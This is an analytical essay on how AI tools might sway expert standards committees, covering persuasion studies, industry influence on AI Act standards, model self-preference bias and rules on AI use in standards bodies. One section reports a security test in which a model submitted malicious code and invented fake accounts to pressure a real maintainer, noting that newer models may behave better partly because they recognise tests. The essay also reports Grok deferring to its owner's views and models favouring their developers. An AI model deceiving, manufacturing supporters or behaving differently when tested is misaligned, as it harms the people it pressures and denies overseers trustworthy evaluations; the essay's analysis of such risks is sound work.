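Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere measured how persuasive AI can be when it is used to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

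The human opponents included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they voted on which issues to use, received about eight hours' pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

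| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

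Across the 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that people responded to how much evidence they received and, much like Wagner's overloaded regulators, couldn't check all of it. But the correlation is between a few group averages, so it doesn't prove that false claims work as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to an AI or a professional canvasser could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

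Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found less fading over a shorter period, with 36 to 42 per cent of the effect left after a month.

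### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments paid people to discuss a subject, which a chatbot cannot normally make them do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) therefore tested conditions closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

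Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies.

Two commentators had reached similar views. Simon argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli reported in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) finding no real-world evidence of AI persuasion to match the laboratory results. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment.

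### Why the effects differ so much

The covert arguments moved opinion by about a point in eight weeks, whereas Williams-Ceci's equally unannounced suggestions had a clear effect in one sitting, so secrecy alone can't explain the small result. Telling people about the persuasion doesn't seem to add much either. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by about 9 points, and the announcement made no detectable difference. Removing the AI's facts and counterarguments did weaken the effect.

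A more likely explanation is how much argument people receive and how much attention they pay to it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, participants typically spent 14 minutes on one policy. In Williams-Ceci's experiment, they had to write an essay while suggestions kept appearing. The covert chatbot could address the subject only when users brought it up, and many may seldom have done so.

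In this respect, committee work resembles a laboratory experiment more than everyday chatbot use. Members meet to discuss the subject, and any AI draft or summary they open is about that subject, so Simon's bottleneck of getting people's attention largely disappears.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. The covert arguments were spread across the eight weeks of ordinary use, and the open conversation came afterwards, so more of the covert arguments' effect could have faded before the final measurement. Fading is a serious drawback for a political campaign that starts months before an election. It matters less on a standards committee, because a change of mind only has to last until the vote, and the standard may then stay in force for years.

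A draft lacks a chatbot's advantage of being able to reply to the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a single written message from it, a gap of about three points. Those figures imply that the written message alone still moved people by about seven points.

In most of these persuasion experiments, the models were also instructed to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side changed people's positions, but the same models had no detectable effect when they only gave information. This is reassuring for a committee that asks an ordinary model a few questions, but less so for one that uses its summaries, because a model can affect the outcome by leaving something out.

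Another limitation of all the persuasion results is that they mostly measure opinions. A committee can adopt a slanted sentence without any member changing their mind, because nobody noticed the slant or thought it was worth an argument, so a small average change in opinion does not show that the text of a standard is safe. Peters and Chin-Yee, and Cunningham and colleagues, measured text and found large distortions, but they did not involve any readers, so the two kinds of evidence need to be combined.

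### Whether expertise protects a committee

Experts are probably harder to mislead about their own subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues offer a little evidence for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the better-informed group were members of the public with some knowledge of a policy, and most of AI's lead remained even among them.

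*Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted scans with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid. Six people is a small group, and the aid was not a language model, but the result counts against the idea that the best experts are least at risk.

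Requarth also cites a study in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Familiarity with AI may not help either. In a study using questions from a law school admission test, people who knew more about AI were more confident in their results with ChatGPT but judged them less accurately.

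Requarth argues that rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing a change in your own view of a problem are different skills. A cardiologist would probably catch a false claim about a heart drug but might not notice that an AI summary had made side effects seem like the main question and cost a minor one. Expertise should therefore protect a committee better against errors in a text than against its framing or omissions.

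Over-reliance on AI advice also depends on what the advice is about. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Although people usually kept their answer, a tool biased in one direction can shift the overall result considerably if it changes a third of disputed judgements. The participants were not experts and the task had no obvious right answer, so the figure may be too high for a chemist checking a melting point. It may be more accurate for a panel rating evidence as "low" or "very low", which is also a matter of judgement.

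Discussion could protect a committee, because one member may catch what another missed, but it will work less well if all the members have read the same summary. People may also argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

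A committee could respond by having a named member present any AI-written text and answer for it, so that the others have someone to argue with. Recording who supported what should also help, since experts have reputations to protect, but it could make people reluctant to retract an endorsement. The experiments described here provide no evidence for either effect, and their participants had no professional reputation at stake.

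None of these experiments gave an AI draft to a working expert committee that then deliberated and signed the result. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to look for changes in their thinking that they hadn't noticed. The hernia comparison showed what GPT-5.1 would have recommended, but no panel started from its draft.

A guideline organisation could run the missing experiment on a question that is due for review. It would recruit several small panels, ask each member privately for a provisional recommendation, and give every panel the same studies. Some panels would start from an AI draft that leaned towards treatment, some from a draft that leaned against it, and others from a blank page. If the final recommendations were closer to the drafts than the members' provisional ones were, the drafts would have changed the decision. The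 organisers would have to tell members about the slanted drafts afterwards and ensure that the recommendations were not used in patient care. Recruiting enough specialists would be expensive, but even a dozen panels would provide evidence that studies of online volunteers cannot, however large.

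## Whose interests an AI tool may serve

The organisers of that experiment would choose which way each draft leaned, but a committee using a commercial tool would not know which way its own draft leaned. The draft might lean because a participant or the supplier wanted it to, because of an accident of training, or because the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Some of these causes have occurred outside standards work, and others have been seen only in tests.

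### Who writes the AI Act's standards

A conflict of interest would be most serious if a supplier sold AI to a committee writing rules for AI. The obvious place to look for this is JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that is writing the European standards for the AI Act. Its members have included people from Microsoft, Google and other firms that sell language models.

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of members with their employers. In early 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published *Bias baked in*, for which it searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they took part, or whose colleagues said they did.

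| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, while most of the European companies had one. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the members the Observatory found. Consultants don't have to say publicly whose interests they represent, so it is reasonable to suspect that many work for industry, but the count can't show that all of them do.

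The list was also incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and the Observatory classified the 143 listed experts correctly, corporations and consultancies could have made up between 39 and 68 per cent of the whole committee.

The European Commission gave a different figure in February 2026, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both figures could be right if consultants described themselves as independent, because corporations alone account for only 38 per cent of the Observatory's list. The Commission has no official figures to settle the matter. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.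 Roberts and Ziosi found that many other standards organisations also publish very little about who proposes and drafts their texts.

The Commission defends industry's central role because turning a law into technical specifications takes specialised knowledge and companies will be the main users of the result. This is a strong argument for having AI engineers on the committee, since a requirement that nobody knows how to test wouldn't protect anyone, but a weaker one for letting one company be represented several times. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told the Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

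Other interests do have some power. A small-business association convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. But neither organisation can vote on the standards, because only national bodies vote. The number of participants may also not show who has the most influence. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text.

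### An international text that fell short

In a dispute over quality management, large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21, the European committee, to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as a threat to an organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that the ISO definition would let a company balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary.

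The companies therefore lost an important argument, which counts against the idea that they control the committee. But the Commission could compare the text with a law and refuse to endorse it, and a medical society or an internet working group usually has no outside reviewer with that power.

The result was EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for how providers govern, document and maintain high-risk AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists the other standards as still under development. One of them, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026),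 went to national bodies for comment in May.

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The missing standards were one reason for the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted a delay. The companies did gain time, but nobody has shown that they prolonged the argument to get it.

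To catch up, the two organisations changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft gets a positive result in its public enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. While it lasts, a good objection may have to wait until companies are already using the text, which gives the writers of the first draft more influence.

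The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the whole process was too secretive. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press standards bodies to be more open.

### When a member also supplies the tool

The evidence about JTC 21 concerns people, and nothing made public shows the committee drafting with a member company's model. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can decide how the issues are framed. This work would suit an AI model, which can produce a full draft before other participants have started writing.

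Suppose a Microsoft employee on a standards committee proposes a sentence saying that providers "should consider" an outside audit. The other members know who proposed it and can take that into account. If Microsoft's AI assistant suggests the same sentence to a trade-union expert, who accepts it, the sentence reaches the committee as the union's own. Microsoft would then have a second way to influence the text, which its employees on the committee might not know about.

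This could happen without Microsoft intending it. Companies publish extensively on how they think AI should be governed, and a model trained on those documents may present their position as normal practice. Depending on the contract, a supplier might also be able to see what members ask its tool, and so learn which objections they are preparing. The firm's two roles create a conflict of interest, but influence through the tool is so far only a possibility.

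A broader study of the industry's methods doesn't close that gap. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies influence AI regulation into 27 patterns. These include lobbying, hiring former officials, exaggerating what a technology can do, and setting standards in consortia that exclude other interested groups. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and develop the list. The researchers then searched 100 news articles for the patterns and found 249 instances.

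The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the experts had put together, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

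In this study, an instance is a news report of a tactic, whether or not the tactic worked. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that a rule had changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They add, in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes beyond their data.

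The study adds little on standards. Neither of its two patterns about standard-setting was among the ten most common, perhaps because reporters seldom cover technical committees. It cites the Observatory's report instead of providing a separate count. None of the 27 patterns covers a company supplying the software that rule-makers use to write.

### Adverts beside medical answers

A tool can also depend on money from companies with a stake in its answers. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for medical literature, is free to verified clinicians in the United States and earns money from advertising, much of it for drugs. A member of a guideline panel could use it to check a point during a meeting without the society paying or signing a contract.

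Medical journals have long carried drug adverts. They try to keep their sales staff away from editorial decisions, and all their readers see the same articles, so a critic can point to a biased one. An AI tool, by contrast, writes a new answer to each question. Labelling an advert beside the answer doesn't show readers how the tool chose its sources, so a proper separation of sales from editorial decisions has to cover how studies are selected and ranked as well as the page layout.

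Outsiders could test whether advertising biases an AI tool's answers by asking it the same questions about a drug before, during and after the maker's advertising campaign, and comparing the studies cited and the strength of the wording. Until someone does, the adverts establish that there is a conflict of interest, but not that the answers are biased.

An older piece of free medical software shows how the separation can fail. Practice Fusion gave doctors a system that stored patients' records and displayed alerts about treatment. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. According to the department, the company had let drug firms help choose the guidelines behind some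 alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and, in some cases, draft the wording.

Practice Fusion's alerts would have looked to doctors like clinical advice rather than adverts. The alerts did not come from a language model, and they affected prescriptions rather than the text of a guideline. The case is still much stronger evidence than the mere presence of adverts, because the company admitted selling influence over what its software showed doctors.

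### Models that favour their own kind

A model can also be biased without anyone paying for it. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked several language models to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option with the machine-written description. Human judges, of whom there were only 13, showed a weaker preference for the machine-written descriptions.

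The preference can be narrower still, with a model favouring its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered just as good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger.

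A good model may be right to prefer its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified, because their answers were more often correct. They still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong, though giving them more time to reason reduced the problem. Committees mostly argue about questions without checkable answers, so they would find it hard to tell a justified preference from a biased one.

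In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, with a language model screening the applications. Candidates who had used the same model to write their CVs were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half.

A committee that used a model to sort comments could have a similar problem. The model might rate a comment as clearer or more substantial because the sender had used the same product to write it. This would help whoever shared the secretariat's supplier and hurt an engineer who wrote a short, awkward note about a real fault. None of these experiments involved sorting comments on a standard, and most of the models are now old, so the size of any effect on a committee is unknown. A secretariat could measure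 it fairly easily by having the tool rate several versions of the same comments, some written by people and some reworded by different models.

Some evidence also suggests that models favour their developers. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, included questions that gave a model the chance to promote its developer's products. Kran and colleagues concluded that companies had designed some models to do so. The models' answers alone can't establish that, because a model might have learned the behaviour from its developer's published material. Either way, a committee comparing AI products should not ask one of them to draw up the shortlist.

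It is harder to establish whether a model reflects its maker's outlook than whether it favours its maker's products. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures, then had each model judge how favourable its own descriptions were. Western and Chinese models differed in whom they presented favourably, and so did models from different Western companies. The same model could also describe figures differently in Chinese than in English. These differences could come from the training text, the language or the company's choices, so the experiment does not fully support the paper's title. Whatever the cause, members of an international committee who each consult a model in their own language might receive different accounts of the same dispute.

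### One edit to Grok's instructions

Training a model takes months, but a supplier can change its behaviour in minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each user's question. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

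xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

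This is direct evidence that one edit can change a model's answers for a very large number of people at once without their knowledge. Users noticed within hours because the answers were obviously off topic. An instruction to describe voluntary audits slightly more favorably than compulsory ones would have been much harder to spot, especially for a committee that saw only its own summaries.

Publishing the prompt helps with this kind of change, but it doesn't reveal everything that affects an answer. In July 2025 users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians, and found no instruction in the prompt to do it. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and had looked for the company's or Musk's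 views. The company then changed the prompt to discourage this. If that explanation is right, the model deferred to its owner without being instructed to.

People outside the supplier can sometimes also influence a tool, because the documents it reads may contain text aimed at AI tools rather than people.

### Fake accounts in a security test

A model might put pressure on a committee without anyone asking it to, and this possibility is the hardest to assess. The nearest evidence comes from a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against helping with cyberattacks were off.

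During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make an attack less likely, which weakens the excuse that it had taken the maintainer for part of the exercise. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. A committee therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it would behave well.

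In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models recognising that they were being tested, and the replays can't show how much.

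The test is strong evidence that a capable model can invent supporters to persuade a human gatekeeper when nobody has told it to use only honest methods. It is weaker evidence that a model would have its own interest in what a standards committee decides. The model was being tested for hacking ability, without safeguards that a committee's tool would normally have, and it was probably trying to complete its assigned task.

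No one is known to have steered an expert body's standard in this way. But an IETF chair, like the maintainer, has to judge contributions from people known only by an email address. If several invented engineers each supported a draft in slightly different words, they would look much like a group approaching rough consensus.

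## Rules for AI use in committees and what they leave uncovered

Standards bodies have started writing rules for the use of AI, mostly to stop experts pasting confidential drafts into chatbots and to deal with copyright and unreliable minutes, rather than to guard against invented supporters. ISO and IEC allow or forbid a use according to the type of tool. An advisory board at W3C, which writes standards for the web, leaves the choice to each participant. IEEE, an engineers' association, restricts who may have AI transcribe a meeting. ESTA, a trade association that writes technical standards for the entertainment industry, bans AI from standards work altogether.

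### What ISO and IEC allow

The most detailed of these rules are in IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which applies to every officer and expert in their technical work. The current version, 2.0, was out by the end of June 2026, when ANSI, the US member of ISO, announced it in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026).

The guidance divides AI tools by who obtained the licence. Individual tools are ones people get for themselves, including paid subscriptions. A country's member of ISO or IEC provides national tools under a secure licence, and the two organisations' secretariats provide ISO/IEC tools.

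| Use | Individual tools | National tools | ISO/IEC tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating or transcribing committee meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improving or translating emails, without revealing confidential data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing or formatting a draft standard to make its language clearer | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Creating or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
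| Translating a draft to help people understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means the answer depends on trials by national members and on later decisions. The list is illustrative, so a use missing from it isn't necessarily forbidden.

Every use in the table has a "yes" in the last column. An expert may not use a private chatbot subscription to tidy a sentence in a draft, but may use ISO's own tool. This makes sense for protecting confidential and copyrighted text, which a secure licence should keep out of a supplier's training data. But a licence doesn't make the edit more accurate, and an edit for clarity can change a requirement. For example, a model asked to make "should normally" more direct might well produce "shall".

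The two organisations have some rules about content. Members must not use AI to replace their attendance, participation or decision-making, and they must check its output. With help from the secretariats, they are also supposed to ensure that any data used to train the tools has been screened for bias, but a committee has no practical way to screen the training data of a commercial supplier's model. The guidance lists transparency as a principle but contains no instruction for members to tell one another when AI has written or edited a passage.

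ISO's earlier rules were stricter. In version 1.1, from March 2025, ISO told committees not to use AI-generated text or images in any ISO content. It tolerated ChatGPT for research and did not yet supply an AI tool of its own. Version 2.0 permits generated text and images if the tool comes from ISO, IEC or, where permitted, a national member. It is unclear whether such a tool may write a whole new clause, because the version's table mentions only editing.

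At least one summary, PulseAugur's *IEC and ISO restrict AI use in drafting technical standards*, reported the new guidance as a ban on using AI tools to edit draft standards. An AI model wrote the summary from a single social media post that referred to "individual tools". The model left out the word "individual", which turned a rule about licences into a general prohibition. Peters and Chin-Yee found similar omissions of qualifiers in AI summaries of medical research.

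### Personal choice, approved tools or a total ban

The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) is non-binding advice. The board endorsed it on 24 March 2026, but neither W3C nor its members have. According to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*, Hidde de Vries, an AI sceptic, and Elena Lape, a more optimistic colleague, wrote it together. De Vries wrote in a blog post, *LLMs in the standards process*, that the text records what the board mostly agrees on and is milder than his own opinions.

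The board treats the use of a model as a personal choice and holds each person responsible for the result. It recommends models for writing demonstrations and tests, editing text, looking for gaps in a standard and suggesting names for new features. It warns that models can produce subtle errors and may lack information about recent discussions in meetings or by email. Another concern is "second-hand burdening", in which one person saves time by generating a long argument that everyone else must spend time reading.

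The board's warning about minutes is the most relevant to influence on decisions. W3C groups traditionally have a participant write the minutes by hand, so a person has to interpret how the room understood a discussion. The board says that a model left to do this entirely by itself could attribute remarks to the wrong people or in a biased way, and fill the minutes with irrelevant detail.

IEEE's rule is narrower. The operations manual of IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, lets an officer of a committee or subgroup record or transcribe a meeting with an IEEE-approved AI application. Nobody else may record any part of the meeting. The application must allow only that officer or authorised staff to start or obtain a transcript, which rules out the note-taking bots participants sometimes bring to online meetings. The officer may use the recording only to write the minutes.

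A procedures committee recommended this wording without objection on 8 September 2025, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2025). It also recommended a slide telling participants about the restriction. The rule controls who holds a record of what people said, but it does not require anyone to check that the AI transcript matches what they said.

ESTA's *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2026) goes furthest. Its Technical Standards Council decided on 28 January 2026 that any use of AI was inappropriate in developing standards by consensus, because the process depends on human understanding and judgement. Participants may not use AI to write a draft, form an opinion on one or support their vote. They may not give a draft or published standard to an AI tool for any purpose. The policy also binds members of the public who comment.

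If ESTA suspects a breach, it asks the person for an explanation and runs the text through detection software to look for "AI fingerprints". If the software finds them, ESTA dismisses the comment or vote and calls the dismissal irrevocable, although the person can appeal. Existing detectors often flag human writing, especially by people working in a second language, but ESTA assumes that the fingerprints prove a machine wrote the text.

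The penalty is also badly matched to the purpose of public review. If an engineer found a real danger in a standard for stage rigging and asked a chatbot to improve the wording of the report, ESTA would dismiss the comment, including the warning. ESTA would be safer investigating any specific technical fault that a comment reports, whatever it decides about the sender.

ESTA defines AI as any machine or process that does what normally requires human intelligence. This definition is so broad that the ban seems to cover translation software, perhaps spellcheckers, and probably the AI detectors ESTA uses. Still, ESTA is the only one of these bodies to give human judgement as its main reason for acting. A flat ban is also easy to understand and can discourage honest members from using AI. But ESTA can't detect when a member reads an AI summary, changes their mind and writes the comment by hand,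 and it accepts that compliance depends on trust.

### Gaps between the agenda and the minutes

The four bodies leave different parts of a committee's work uncovered.

| Stage | ISO and IEC | W3C Advisory Board | IEEE's recording rule | ESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Any tool for brainstorming | Individual choice | Not covered | General ban only |
| Evidence | Any tool for research, if people check the sources | Individual choice, with a warning about subtle errors | Not covered | No reliance on AI in forming opinions |
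| Drafting | ISO/IEC tools, and perhaps national ones | Individual choice, with editing among the benefits | Not covered | Banned |
| Comment resolution | No specific rule, but AI may not replace decision-making | Individual choice, but not among the uses or risks discussed | Not covered | Dismissal of AI-written comments, but no specific rule on sorting |
| Minutes | Officers, with a licensed tool | Warning against leaving them entirely to a model | Officers, with an approved tool | General ban only |

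Comment resolution is the most serious gap. According to ISO's *What is Online Standards Development (OSD)*, the committee manager can "pre-work, sort and resolve comments" on the online platform where ISO committees write their drafts. A manager who had a model group 400 comments and suggest an answer to each could reasonably claim that people still made the decisions, even though the committee would be deciding on the model's groups and answers. Investigators concluded that the American Psychological Association's ethics director had influenced its interrogation guidelines in much the same way.

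ISO and IEC's rules for agendas and evidence are also limited. They let people use any tool for research as long as they check its sources. Checking would catch an invented study, but not the omission of a relevant one. Nor would anyone think to look for a topic that the tool had dropped from a list of proposals.

ESTA's ban is nominally the widest, but its detailed rules cover people who sit on a voting body or send in comments. They count non-voting members as participants, but it is unclear whether this includes staff who prepare the papers but are not members of the body.

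Overall, the ISO/IEC and IEEE rules do more to protect confidentiality and copyright than the content of decisions. ISO's catalogue entry for the *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* highlights confidentiality, intellectual property and data protection. These concerns are legitimate, and a leak of one country's negotiating position could itself affect a standard. But a committee could follow all the rules on licences and still adopt a slanted summary.

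### One assistant for every ISO committee

ISO began piloting its own AI assistant, the ISO Companion, in April 2025 and opened it to the whole ISO community that October, according to ISO's release notes. The Companion writes its answers using passages it retrieves from a set of official documents. ISO's published list of these documents includes the rules for technical work, the house style, decisions of the technical management board and the guidance on AI.

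According to ISO's access page, experts can open the Companion from the platforms for drafting, documents and meetings, but not from the one for ballots. Since September 2026 they have been able to ask it which votes are open and when they close. In October it gained access to the titles and descriptions of committee documents, but it still couldn't read or summarise their contents.

For now, the Companion mostly answers questions about procedure. Wrong answers can still matter, because an expert who is misinformed about when an objection is allowed may not raise it. The Companion can also translate any passage that a user selects in a draft. If it turned a recommendation into a requirement in one language, experts reading that translation might object to a requirement that isn't in the draft, or fail to object to the actual wording.

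One change to the Companion can affect many committees at once. ISO upgraded the tool's underlying model in June 2025 and again in April 2026, but its release notes don't name either model. An edit to the standing instructions, like the one that changed Grok's answers, could reach every committee using the tool within minutes. Committees might not notice the edit if the answers stayed on topic.

The drafting platform is spreading too. ISO's committees use it for new projects unless they request an exemption, according to ANSI, and ISO says the platform is available for 90 per cent of ISO publications. CEN's *Drafting in the Online Standard Development (OSD) tool* makes it the default in Europe for most projects created since 1 July 2026. Committees can opt out only if the platform lacks a technical function they need or is inaccessible to one of their members. CEN is still testing the platform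 for harmonised standards, which support European laws such as the AI Act.

Whoever runs a shared platform can put the same question to every committee that uses it. ISO's *OSD release notes* list a check, added to the platform in December 2025, that flags terms for which differences between women and men might matter. This seems a useful reminder when writing a standard on protective clothing, for example, and the committee can see the flag and decide how to respond. An AI assistant on the platform that favored one wording would reach every committee in the same way, but its influence would be harder to see.

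Nobody has shown that the Companion has influenced the content of a standard, and a shared tool has advantages. ISO can test it once, negotiate strong privacy terms and offer it to experts whose employers wouldn't pay for one. If ISO provided nothing, many experts would probably use private chatbots that nobody had vetted. National tools would add some variety if ISO and IEC changed the "maybe" entries in their table to "yes". ISO could reduce the remaining risk by publishing each model's name and the date it came into use, and by running every new version on the same set of old drafts and comments before release.

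### Records of who wrote what

ISO and IEC's drafting platform already keeps part of a provenance record. It stores past versions of a draft, and since December 2025 it has shown who made each comment or tracked change, with the date and time, and who resolved each comment. Since April 2026 users have been able to export all the comments to a single spreadsheet with their status and the reasons for each decision. Investigators of the psychologists' task force needed months of work on old emails to establish some facts of this kind.

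The platform records who entered a sentence but not necessarily where the sentence came from. A full provenance record would show this, including any instructions given to a model. Without those instructions, nobody can tell whether a secretary asked for a neutral summary or for the best case in favour of one option. The Companion keeps past conversations, but users have been able to delete theirs since October 2025, so it isn't a reliable archive.

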